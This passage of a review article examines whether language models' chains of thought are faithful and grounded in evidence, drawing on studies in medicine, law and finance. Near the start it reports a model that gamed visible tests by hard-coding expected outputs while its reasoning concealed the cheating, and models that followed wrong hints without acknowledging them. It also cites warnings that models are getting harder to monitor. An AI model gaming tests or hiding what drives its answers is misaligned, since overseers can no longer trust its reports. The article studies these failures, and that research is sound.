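The framework also helps explain how training can produce unfaithful chains. Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer, the model learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned it. Four modified training methods, designed to make the answer depend more on the chain, made the model mention the guess much more often.

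In another experiment, a larger Gemma model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. It often cheated by writing a table of the expected outputs into the program. With ordinary training, this almost never showed in its chains of thought. Three of the modified methods made the cheating much easier to see there, but the model kept cheating and still failed most of the hidden tests.

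### Does an explanation have to be complete?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone has tested its faithfulness. They set out four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** the steps matter, so replacing one with its opposite should affect the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer rests on the written steps and not on some other factor.
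- **Completeness:** the chain includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

They illustrate the second condition with a right triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. Its perimeter is 30 cm, but the prompt includes the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might work out the sides correctly, then copy the total from the hint and answer 32 without mentioning the hint, so the chain would look like a calculation.

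Soundness fits less well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, since a model's explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary. It is clearer to treat soundness as a separate question about whether the reasoning is good.

They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument relied on the chain being a faithful account of the model's computation. If the chain is not faithful, those methods and arguments could fail.

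Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A transformer performs many computations in parallel, and a short text can describe only some of them. In their experiments with three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of chains unfaithful, but other tests often gave a different result. In one setting, replacing the flagged chains with dots changed the answer 60% of the time, so the answer often depended on the written reasoning.

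They also found that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once when more chains are sampled. With a professor's hint, the probability that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, but below 50% for the other two models. The 90% figure is weaker support than it sounds, because a 13% chance of a mention in each chain would be enough to produce about that result. At that rate, someone who read a single chain would usually miss the hint. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was a metadata tag or a visual mark.

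Their stronger evidence is that an unmentioned hint can act partly through the chain. For example, a hint might lead a model to recall facts that favour one option, and the model might then choose that option because of them. The chain would accurately show how the facts led to the answer but omit the hint that led the model to recall them.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain need not describe every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. But leaving out a hint that changed the answer is a serious fault when the purpose is to find out where the answer came from.

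An incomplete chain of thought is most informative when the model can't do the task without it, because the model then has to write down intermediate results and use them. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports exceptions in four Qwen and Gemma models.

Models can now do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026). Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that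 models reason better without visible steps as their underlying ability to predict text improves, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect.

Faithfulness is difficult to measure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that after training for shorter chains, the chains mostly became less useful for predicting a model's answers to related questions. The models still acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before, so a single faithfulness score would have hidden one of these results. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) examined automatic detectors of unfaithful chains and traced over 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts to random variation between runs. They also proved that tests of how answers respond to changes can't distinguish a chain the model used from one it didn't use if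 both produce the same responses.

### Cited cells and false facts

Data can itself contain hints. A patient's record may contain a colleague's suspected diagnosis, and a table of loan applications may include an earlier model's prediction. A model could adopt such a value as its answer and then justify it with other fields. The closest example in Young's study is the metadata hint, a labelled field containing an answer. In about 30% of the cases where this hint changed the answer, the chain of thought did not acknowledge it.

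Citing a cell doesn't show that the answer depended on it, either. Suppose the football tables gave Portugal's real capital, and a model wrote, "The countries table lists Lisbon as the capital." A reader could look up the cell to confirm the quotation, and the same check would catch a misquoted value, like the shifting release dates. But if the model would have answered Lisbon with that cell blank or altered, the cell didn't determine the answer, and looking it up wouldn't reveal this.

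The opposite problem arises when the chain is faithful but a fact in it contradicts the table. In the altered tables, Portugal's capital is Porto. A model might recall Lisbon, write it in its chain and take its answer from there. The reasoning would show how the model reached its answer, but the answer would be wrong. The chain would determine the answer, the prompt would add nothing further, and replacing Lisbon with Faro in the chain would change the answer to Faro. All three of Jia and colleagues' conditions would hold, because they concern the route from the prompt to the answer, not whether a fact in the chain came from the prompt or from the model's parametric knowledge.

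## How do these methods perform in medicine?

On many clinical tasks, models scored slightly lower when researchers told them to reason step by step. Including relevant evidence in the prompt made a much larger difference. In a test on biomedical research questions, adding the relevant abstract raised the accuracy of direct answers by 18 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the detailed comparisons used small models or ones from 2024 and 2025, so they are a better guide to how these methods fail than to how often the newest models make mistakes.

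### Written steps and clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from hospital records, case reports and online consultations, and the tasks included classifying diseases, extracting clinical events and answering questions. The models had to return only an answer in one condition and reason step by step before answering in the other. Each model answered once per question, so the study did not test self-consistency.

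The step-by-step instruction lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. Gemini-2.5-flash lost 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and GPT-4o lost 3.5, each from a score of about 44 or 45 when answering directly. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points. Weaker models generally lost more. The researchers also tested four rewordings of the prompts on four of the models, and the instruction still lowered their scores.

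To see when chain-of-thought prompting did the most harm, Wu and colleagues sorted each model's responses into ten groups by chain length and compared them with direct answers to the same cases. GPT-4o's loss, relative to its direct score, grew from roughly 5% in the group with the shortest chains to 15% in the group with the longest. For Me-LLaMA 70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%. Harder cases lead to longer chains, but difficulty can't fully explain the growing loss, because direct scores on the same cases fell much less. Errors can build up in a long chain, but misreading a record may also cause a model to write more before answering.

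The researchers also measured how far each chain stayed with the contents of the record. A program extracted the medical concepts from both texts, and they calculated

overlap = (concepts in both) / (concepts in either),

coverage = (concepts in both) / (concepts in the record).

If a record contains five concepts and the chain contains four, with three in both, the overlap is 0.5 (three of the six distinct concepts) and the coverage is 0.6 (three of the record's five). When either measure was high, scores were higher and writing out steps lowered them less.

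This supports the idea that steps do less harm when they stay close to the evidence, but the measure counts only which concepts appear. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the chains noticed models treating conditions from a patient's past as current. A chain with that mistake can still have a high overlap, because the condition appears in the record. Numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests were more common in the chains that led to wrong answers.

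In a further check, OpenAI's o3 graded chains of thought from four models on three tasks based on hospital records, such as predicting whether a patient would die. In 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's, it flagged claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported. The expert reviewed a sample of these flags and agreed with about 97% of them.

### Is the reasoning to blame?

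The size of the losses is uncertain, partly because Wu and colleagues scored question answering and summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. A correct answer in different words loses points, and a model may word its answer differently after writing a chain. The other six kinds of task used accuracy or similar measures, but the overall score averages these with the ROUGE scores.

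The two conditions also don't cleanly separate reasoning from no reasoning. The study included several Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With the mode on, a model probably wrote a chain of thought even when the prompt asked only for an answer. The table gives the average scores.

| Model and reasoning mode | Answer only | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off | 33.9 | 33.3 |
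| Qwen3-8B, on | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, off | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, on | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, off | 39.3 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, on | 41.0 | 34.5 |

Turning the reasoning mode on raised the answer-only scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Instructing the models to lay out steps in the response lowered the scores, whether reasoning mode was on or off. Based on this study, someone using a current reasoning model on clinical text could reasonably leave out the instruction and keep reasoning mode on.

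Some of the losses may come from responses that never reached a usable answer. Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, show how large this effect can be. They adapted Gemma 4 31B, an open model, to maternal and child health and tested it on 217 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differ in details that change the correct diagnosis, and the model got credit for a pair only if it diagnosed both cases correctly.

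With its reasoning turned off, the model got 53.5% of the pairs right. With up to 3,000 tokens per response for reasoning, it got 45.2%, but 94 of its 434 responses contained no usable answer, mostly because it was still reasoning near the limit. When the researchers had it finish those responses, its score rose to 63.6%. A program could find a diagnosis already stated in 75 of the 94 unfinished responses, and in 67 of those, the finished answer gave the same diagnosis.

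Wu and colleagues' results may include a similar effect. Their analysis of medical concepts included only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when writing out steps, which suggests that some models often failed to give one.

Step-by-step prompting did better in a study of turning written reports into structured data, which hospitals need to do for research. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, had 15 models fill in fields such as tumour type and grade from about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. They compared six prompting methods in 105 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows how often each method came first.

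| Method | Times ranked first |
|---|---|
| Sequence of smaller questions, designed by hand | 37 |
| Three worked examples | 28 |
| One worked example | 13 |
| Self-consistency | 11 |
| Chain of thought with examples | 10 |
| Instructions only | 6 |

Chain-of-thought prompting improved on plain instructions by 8.2% on average, and self-consistency by 6.1%. These averages appear to cover only the combinations in which each method performed best, so they exaggerate the gains a user should expect. Examples without reasoning steps performed best about twice as often as the two methods with steps. The best models scored close to the level of agreement between human experts, so models can often produce accurate records from reports if the fields are clearly defined.

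### Answers with and without the evidence

In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) removed the evidence to see how much the answers depended on it, which none of the comparisons above did. They used PubMedQA, a set of 1,000 research questions, each of which can be answered from the abstract of a particular paper. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and two versions of MedGemma, which is Gemma with further medical training.

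Each model answered directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and by majority vote over five reasoning chains. In a fourth condition, if the model's chain fell short of a set length, a program sent back the question and the chain so far and asked the model to continue reflecting. The table gives accuracy without the abstract and then with it. Its last row shows the fourth condition with a minimum length of about 1,024 tokens.

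| Method | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 43.3% → 74.7% | 21.2% → 60.0% | 33.4% → 73.1% | 24.2% → 60.3% | 40.2% → 58.5% |
| Steps | 35.3% → 77.4% | 18.1% → 68.4% | 24.2% → 56.2% | 20.1% → 64.7% | 18.0% → 58.6% |
| Vote over five chains | 42.1% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 70.1% | 32.5% → 74.3% | 23.9% → 70.1% | 33.7% → 63.1% |
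| Long reasoning | 50.0% → 70.1% | 42.1% → 61.3% | 39.1% → 63.8% | 40.1% → 65.3% | 40.1% → 59.0% |

When the models weren't given the abstract, reasoning in steps lowered accuracy for all five, although two of the drops were small enough to be uncertain. Self-consistency voting recovered some of the loss but never clearly beat answering directly. The possible answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. Several models scored well below that, perhaps because they often chose "maybe" when they didn't know, so their low scores may partly reflect how they guess.

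Given the abstract, Gemma 3 27B scored 60.0% when it answered directly, 68.4% with chain-of-thought prompting, and 70.1% with a vote over several chains. The 1.7-point gain from voting is within the margin of error. Voting helped MedGemma 4B much more. A single chain lowered its accuracy by 17 points compared with answering directly, and a vote over five chains recovered the loss. Its mistakes seem to have varied from one chain to the next, which is when voting works best.

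Longer reasoning had opposite effects depending on whether the prompt included the evidence. On MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 biomedical questions given without any supporting text, raising the minimum reasoning length from 128 to 1,024 tokens increased MedGemma 27B's score from 58.1% to 80.1%, about 20 points above the 59.9% it scored when answering directly. A vote over five reasoning chains scored 76.9%. This is strong evidence that reasoning steps can help a model use medical knowledge from its training. The gain was smaller on PubMedQA without the abstract, where the longest reasoning added 7 points to the direct score. Many of those questions depend on what one study found, which the model may never have learned.

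When given the abstract, all five models scored 7 to 13 points below their best results at the longest reasoning length. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that after a model finds the answer in the text, further reasoning can lead it to a wrong one. MedGemma 4B changed 13.2% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones as it continued reasoning, compared with 1.8% for MedGemma 27B on MIRAGE, though these rates come from different question sets as well as different models.

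Agreement among chains was a useful sign that these models had answered correctly. On 7,200 questions with four options, all five chains agreed for 15.3% of the right answers and only 0.7% of the wrong ones. If half the answers were right, unanimous answers would be correct about 96% of the time, but only about 8% of answers would be unanimous. The chains of the stronger models in Ding's study agreed far more often and were also wrong far more often when they did, so a hospital would have to check how reliable agreement is for its own model.

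This experiment used the right abstracts and did not alter their findings. The results show that the models made good use of evidence on average, but not that a given answer would have changed if the study had found the opposite.

### Hiding facts from the question

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested how answers depend on particular facts in stronger models. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The procedure had three parts:

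1. The model answered and gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a short quotation from the question.
2. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time in the question with a marker that showed something was missing.
3. The model answered the shortened question, and the researchers checked whether its answer had changed.

In a separate test, the researchers added a line to the question saying that a wrong option was correct. The model then explained its reasoning in two to four sentences and chose an answer.

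| Result | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on full questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy with one passage hidden | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Hidden passages that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that many of the written steps did not cause the answers. But they removed evidence from the question and let the model write its own reasoning, and a case often contains more evidence than a diagnosis needs. One question described a baby with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Hiding the words "recurrent bacterial infections" left the other two signs, and the next sentence still mentioned the infections, so a good doctor would give the same diagnosis. Jiang, Ibrahim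 and Teo (2026) also object, in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that this test can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats other evidence.

Hiding passages lowered accuracy for all three models, as expected if the passages mattered. The paper also reports that hiding passages improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares percentages of very different numbers of questions. For ChatGPT-5, hiding a passage corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. Since the model had got 92 right and 8 wrong, hiding passages corrected about 2.5 answers in every hundred and spoiled about 4.6.

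The hints are more worrying because accuracy fell by 65 points or more for every model, and two of the three never mentioned the hint. However, the researchers searched only for phrases containing the word "hint", and they searched only short explanations. Young found that acknowledgements are much rarer in these than in the full reasoning. A model might also treat a flat statement that an answer is correct as an instruction. Even so, a referral letter or an earlier note in a patient's record can state a wrong diagnosis just as flatly.

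The answer pattern that misled older models in Turpin and colleagues' test had almost no effect here. When the correct option in the worked examples was always B, the models wrongly chose B on at most 2% of the test questions.

### Changing facts in the question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details instead of hiding them. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions with 30 kinds of edit, 13 to the question and 17 to the model's chain of thought. One edit changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote a chain of thought about the acute form and answered with the same drug as before the edit.

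The main measure is how often the chain fails to mention an edit and the answer also stays the same. It covers edits that reverse a symptom, change its severity, or change the patient's age or sex. Across the 11 models whose chains the researchers could read, this happened 72.9% of the time, ranging from 26% for Meditron-7B, a weak medical model, to 96% for BioMistral-7B, whose chains were very short.

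Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A doctor might also not mention a change of age that didn't affect treatment. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful chain should still include the new fact, which is a demanding standard. The 72.9% figure combines chains that omit an unimportant detail with chains that get the case wrong, as in the mountain sickness example.

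Based on the published percentages, about 19% of edits changed the answer, and in roughly six out of seven of those cases the chain did not mention the new fact. A reader would see a different diagnosis but not the fact that changed it. Some of these changes may have had little to do with the new fact, because harmless edits changed answers about as often. The two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful.

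Two other tests suggest that the chains contributed little. In the first, the researchers cut chains in half, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced an important word, then let the model continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points. In the second test, writing out steps lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points among nine open models, though Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.1. As in general tests of faithfulness, a chain matters little when a model can answer the question without one. The edits also left the question intact, so a model could work out or recall the answer again.

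Most of the 14 models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The three commercial models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For these three, the researchers saved only the answers, so the 72.9% figure does not apply to them.

Adewuyi and colleagues tested grounding more strictly, using pairs of cases that differed in details that should change the diagnosis. At best, their model diagnosed both cases correctly in 63.6% of pairs.

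### Patient records in tables

Exam questions describe one patient in a few sentences, but hospitals store much of their data in tables of diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, often as codes. In *EHRStruct*, Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025) tested 20 models on 2,200 questions about such tables, half from simulated patients and half from a database of real intensive-care stays. They also built a method called EHRMaster, in which the model plans a solution, matches the plan to the table's columns and, where possible, writes code for a computer to run.

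The table gives results for the simulated patients. The last two rows use balanced accuracy, for which guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 with EHRMaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering rows (two tasks) | 79%, 51% | 98%, 58% | 29%, 34% | 100%, 100% |
| Counting | 52% | 92% | 32% | 96% |
| Averaging | 56% | 82% | 41% | 96% |
| Adding up | 48% | 83% | 21% | 94% |
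| Comparing values over time (two tasks) | 70%, 84% | 100%, 100% | 19%, 16% | 100%, 100% |
| Predicting death | 55.6% | 58.7% | 55.6% | 62.3% |
| Predicting disease | 53.2% | 54.1% | No valid output | 54.0% |

Gemini 2.5 read and calculated far better than Gemini 1.5, a model from the previous year, but still got about one in six calculations wrong. Gemini 1.5 with EHRMaster outscored it on almost every task answerable from the data alone. Medical training did not help, as the nine specialised medical models scored at most 33% on any of these tasks, although most of them were also small or old.

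Every model performed close to chance on the prediction tasks, and code helped little. The models may still have read the tables correctly, because a record may not contain enough information to predict whether a patient will die. The study does not include results for doctors or statistical models on the same data. The two kinds of task have to be judged separately, because a model can report a patient's last three potassium values perfectly and still draw a poor conclusion from them.

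Yang and colleagues did not compare answers with and without written reasoning steps, and they did not alter the records. A test could change a patient's coded diagnosis or laboratory value and check whether the model's conclusion changes accordingly, as ContraTable does for football data.

### Frontier models on whole cases

Newer models do well on harder clinical material than most of these tests contain. Jiang and colleagues review several studies from 2026. In one, Brodeur and colleagues compared an advanced model with several hundred physicians, and compared its second opinions with those of doctors in a real emergency department. The model matched or exceeded the physicians on triage and on reasoning under uncertainty, as long as the information was in text.

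Rao and colleagues tested 21 frontier models on 29 standardised cases, one stage at a time. The models did best at the final diagnosis and at choosing treatment. They did worst early on, when they had to list the possible diagnoses, because they tended to settle on one too soon. A test that scores only the final answer would not reveal this weakness, and neither would self-consistency, since a vote over final diagnoses discards the alternatives that each chain considered.

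These results make it unsafe to apply the small models' error rates to frontier models, but they don't show whether step-by-step prompts or voting caused the improvement. Exam scores are also a limited guide to how well a model works with records. The same review reports that Alaa and colleagues found that a frontier model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and that model rankings could reverse.

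Du and colleagues came closer to testing grounding, using 1,200 clinical documents in which people had marked how certain each finding was. Models preserved the original level of certainty less than half the time, sometimes turning a possible finding into a definite one. If a scan report lists "possible pneumonia" and most sampled chains give "pneumonia" as the answer, a majority vote will return a diagnosis more certain than the report supports.

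## How do these methods perform in law, finance and laboratory science?

Lawyers, accountants and biologists work from records they can check, such as court decisions, company accounts and gene databases. In tests from law and finance, models often gave matching wrong answers that a check of the records would have caught. Chain-of-thought prompting helped with financial calculations, though running code usually helped more. Its effect on legal reasoning varied from model to model.

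### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions written by lawyers and law students, including 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models answered at temperature 0, without internet access or supplied legal text. Because each model answered only once, the vote combined answers from different models, not repeated samples from one.

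| Multiple-choice result | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Weakest model (Command R) | 57.7% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Vote among the 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting would help someone who had to pick a model without knowing how they ranked. The paper concludes that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

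The vote did worse than the best model because the models made the same errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this figure compares pairs of models, random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively "know" the answers but that no vote can recover them. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

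Some shared errors came from missing evidence, which adding more models to the vote would not have supplied. Two of the hardest questions concerned a 2014 resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a 2024 ruling that the researchers believe was too recent to be in the models' training data.

### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

The Colombian study also checked the laws and rulings that models cited in their free-text answers. Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real source that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a source that did not exist. A program that checked only whether each source existed would have passed almost all the citations. GPT-5.4 graded the citations. A legal team checked a sample and agreed with 91% of its verdicts on whether an answer contained a bad citation.

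In the United States, invented cases have caused more public concern. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations in two case databases. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates include only cases that don't exist and citations whose name and reference number don't match, so they leave out real cases that fail to support the claim, the most common fault in the Colombian answers.

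*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public database of court matters in which AI hallucinations played a part. It had 2,203 entries, and 1,264 of those dated from 2026. The count depends on both how many people use AI for legal work and how often models make mistakes.

Checking legal citations is difficult even with search tools. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 such tools and asked it to find bad citations in legal briefs. It found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were bad. It caught 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because it often had no access to page numbers.

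The result also depends on the database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of one national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. The measured rate of invented citations was 15% to 21% with the first version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the second. A missing entry can make a true citation look false, as with an incomplete knowledge graph.

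Putting legal text in the prompt reduces false citations but doesn't eliminate them. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the precedents that models cited were false, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. Every model made fewer false citations when given legal text, but 22.8% of the citations from o3, a reasoning model, were still false, compared with 5.1% for the older Claude 3 Opus.

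### Legal reasoning in a set order

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on Chinese insider-trading cases. Both main prompts asked for a complete chain of reasoning. One also specified the order of the steps, based on legal practice: how the inside information arose, who knew it, what they traded, what they gained, which law applied and what penalty followed.

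The table shows how much of the experts' analysis each model's answer matched, as a share of its points, first without the set order and then with it. All the models except GPT-4o are reasoning models.

| Model | Points matched |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% → 71.8% |
| o3-mini | 63.6% → 67.4% |
| o1-mini | 72.5% → 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8% → 58.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7% → 55.5% |

Legal experts who read the responses found that the set order led some reasoning models to misapply laws and invent details. The models did better when asked to plan their own order. This fits the advice to leave step-by-step instructions out of prompts for reasoning models, although o3-mini is an exception.

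Without the set order, QwQ-32B's reasoning scored 93.7% for logical coherence but still left out about a third of the experts' points. These omissions matter because legal conclusions build on one another. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that when a model missed a sub-issue or decided it wrongly, the error often carried through to the court's final order.

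*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang and Gray, 2025) found that models used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones. This could be because harder cases take longer and produce more errors. On the hardest task, judging which differences between two cases were legally significant, the models scored 11% to 34%.

Yu and colleagues took one answer per model, as Manrique and colleagues did, so neither study shows how self-consistency performs on legal questions.

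### A question that needs a table and a note

Answering financial questions often requires combining a table with the text around it. *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (2026) reports that a quarter of the questions in a subset of TAT-QA, a benchmark of financial reports, were calculations that needed both the table and the text.

Suppose an invented company's filing contains this table:

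| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 460 |

A note below the table says that revenue for 2025 includes $20 million from a business bought that year. The question is how much revenue grew without the purchase. A model has to take two figures from the table and one from the note, choose the right formula and calculate the result, and it can make a mistake at each step.

| Error | Working | Answer |
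|---|---|---|
| None | (460 − 20 − 400) / 400 | 10% |
| Wrong evidence: misses the note | (460 − 400) / 400 | 15% |
| Wrong formula: divides by the later figure | (460 − 20 − 400) / 440 | 9.1% |
| Wrong arithmetic: gets 50 from the subtraction | 50 / 400 | 12.5% |

Running the calculation as code would prevent only the last error. If the model supplied the wrong figures or formula, the program would still calculate 15% or 9.1% without an arithmetic mistake.

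### Written steps compared with executed code

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) compared written steps with short programs that the model wrote and a computer ran. The prompts contained all the figures, so the models did not have to search for them. The table gives accuracy first with written steps, then with code.

| Model | 238 hard problems | 1,000 easy problems |
|---|---|---|
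| GPT-4o | 65.6% → 83.6% | 86.8% → 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% → 83.6% | 87.7% → 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% → 85.3% | 89.8% → 89.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5% → 61.8% | 83.5% → 74.9% |

Writing code greatly helped GPT-4o and Claude on hard problems but made little difference on easy ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, already did well with written steps. QwQ-32B-Preview did worse with code, so the method's success also depends on how well a model can program.

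The researchers also examined 80 of DeepSeek-R1's failures when using code. The model misread the problem in 20, used the wrong formula in 21 and took the wrong figure in 7. The researchers classed the other 32 as calculation errors, which include mistakes in rounding, units, percentages and signs. A program can make these mistakes even when its arithmetic is correct.

In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, Shu, Liu and Xie (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on questions from FinQA, but the model first had to find the figures by searching about 53,000 passages. With the same search method each time, it scored 61.2% when it answered directly, 68.7% when it wrote out its steps and 74.5% when it used code.

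They also compared a basic system with a full one that added code, better search and repeated checks. Arithmetic errors fell from 208 to 25, and errors in extracting figures fell from 120 to 79. Errors on questions that needed several tables barely changed, from 76 to 77. The drop in arithmetic errors can't be attributed to code alone, because the full system also had better search.

Some of those arithmetic errors may have come from using the wrong formula. In one example, a company's operating expenses rose from $2,847 million to $3,214 million over two years, and the model had to find the compound annual growth rate. The correct calculation is (3,214 / 2,847)^(1/2) − 1, or about 6.25%. When it wrote out its steps, the model halved the total percentage increase and got 6.45%. Shu and colleagues call this an arithmetic error, but the model used the wrong formula and calculated it correctly.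 Running the same formula as code would also have returned 6.45%.

A harder question was what share of revenue came from the Asia-Pacific region. The system found the regional figure, $1,283 million, but took a total of $4,892 million from a nearby paragraph instead of the correct $4,731 million from another table. Its answer would be about 26.2% instead of 27.1%. The error passed the system's own check because both totals looked plausible.

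### Which financial errors are most common?

Calculation errors were the largest group among DeepSeek-R1's failures with code and in the basic system that Shu and colleagues tested. Other studies point to different causes:

- In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), 35 of 50 errors on questions about credit card agreements came from using the wrong formula or contract rule. Arithmetic errors were rare.
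- In *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025), which used executed code on FinQA, 9 of 100 errors came from failing to find the right facts, 7 from faulty questions or answer keys, and the rest from faulty reasoning or computation, which the study counted together.
- In *FinMMDocR* (2025), where models read financial documents as images, the most common problem was misreading the document or failing to find the evidence. Only 5 of 100 errors were arithmetic.

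These differences probably reflect the tasks as much as the models. A system that has to search many documents or read images has more chances to pick up the wrong figure, while one that receives a short text mainly has to choose the right rule. Researchers also distinguish formula errors from arithmetic errors in different ways.

Models sometimes add figures that are not in the data. In *FinChain* (2025), Finance-Qwen calculated a company's value after writing "Assume 500M shares", although the question did not give a share count. *QuantEval* (2026) found that written reasoning steps could worsen errors on finance knowledge questions by adding unsupported assumptions, and some models scored lower with steps than without them.

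Faulty answer keys complicate all these counts. *FinanceReasoning* corrected the answer or clarified the question for 14% of the questions in a test set based on FinQA. Faulty keys may also affect the earlier finding that most errors on FinQA were highly consistent, because a model that gives the right answer every time will appear consistently wrong if the key is wrong.

### Agreement on invoices

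Banks want to know which extracted figures they can accept without a human check. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, using invoices and advertising order forms. Two image-reading models extracted fields such as dates and totals five times per document.

Agreement among the five samples was a weak guide to accuracy. It ranked a correct field above a wrong one only 54% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many wrong values appeared in all five samples.

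The researchers then added checks against the document. A separate program tested whether the value appeared on the page and whether it was where similar documents put it. Other rules checked the content, such as whether the net amount plus tax equalled the total. Combining these signals raised the ranking score to between 91% and more than 99%. With a target error rate of at most 10%, the bank could accept 49% to 72% of fields automatically, compared with at most 7% using the models' own confidence.

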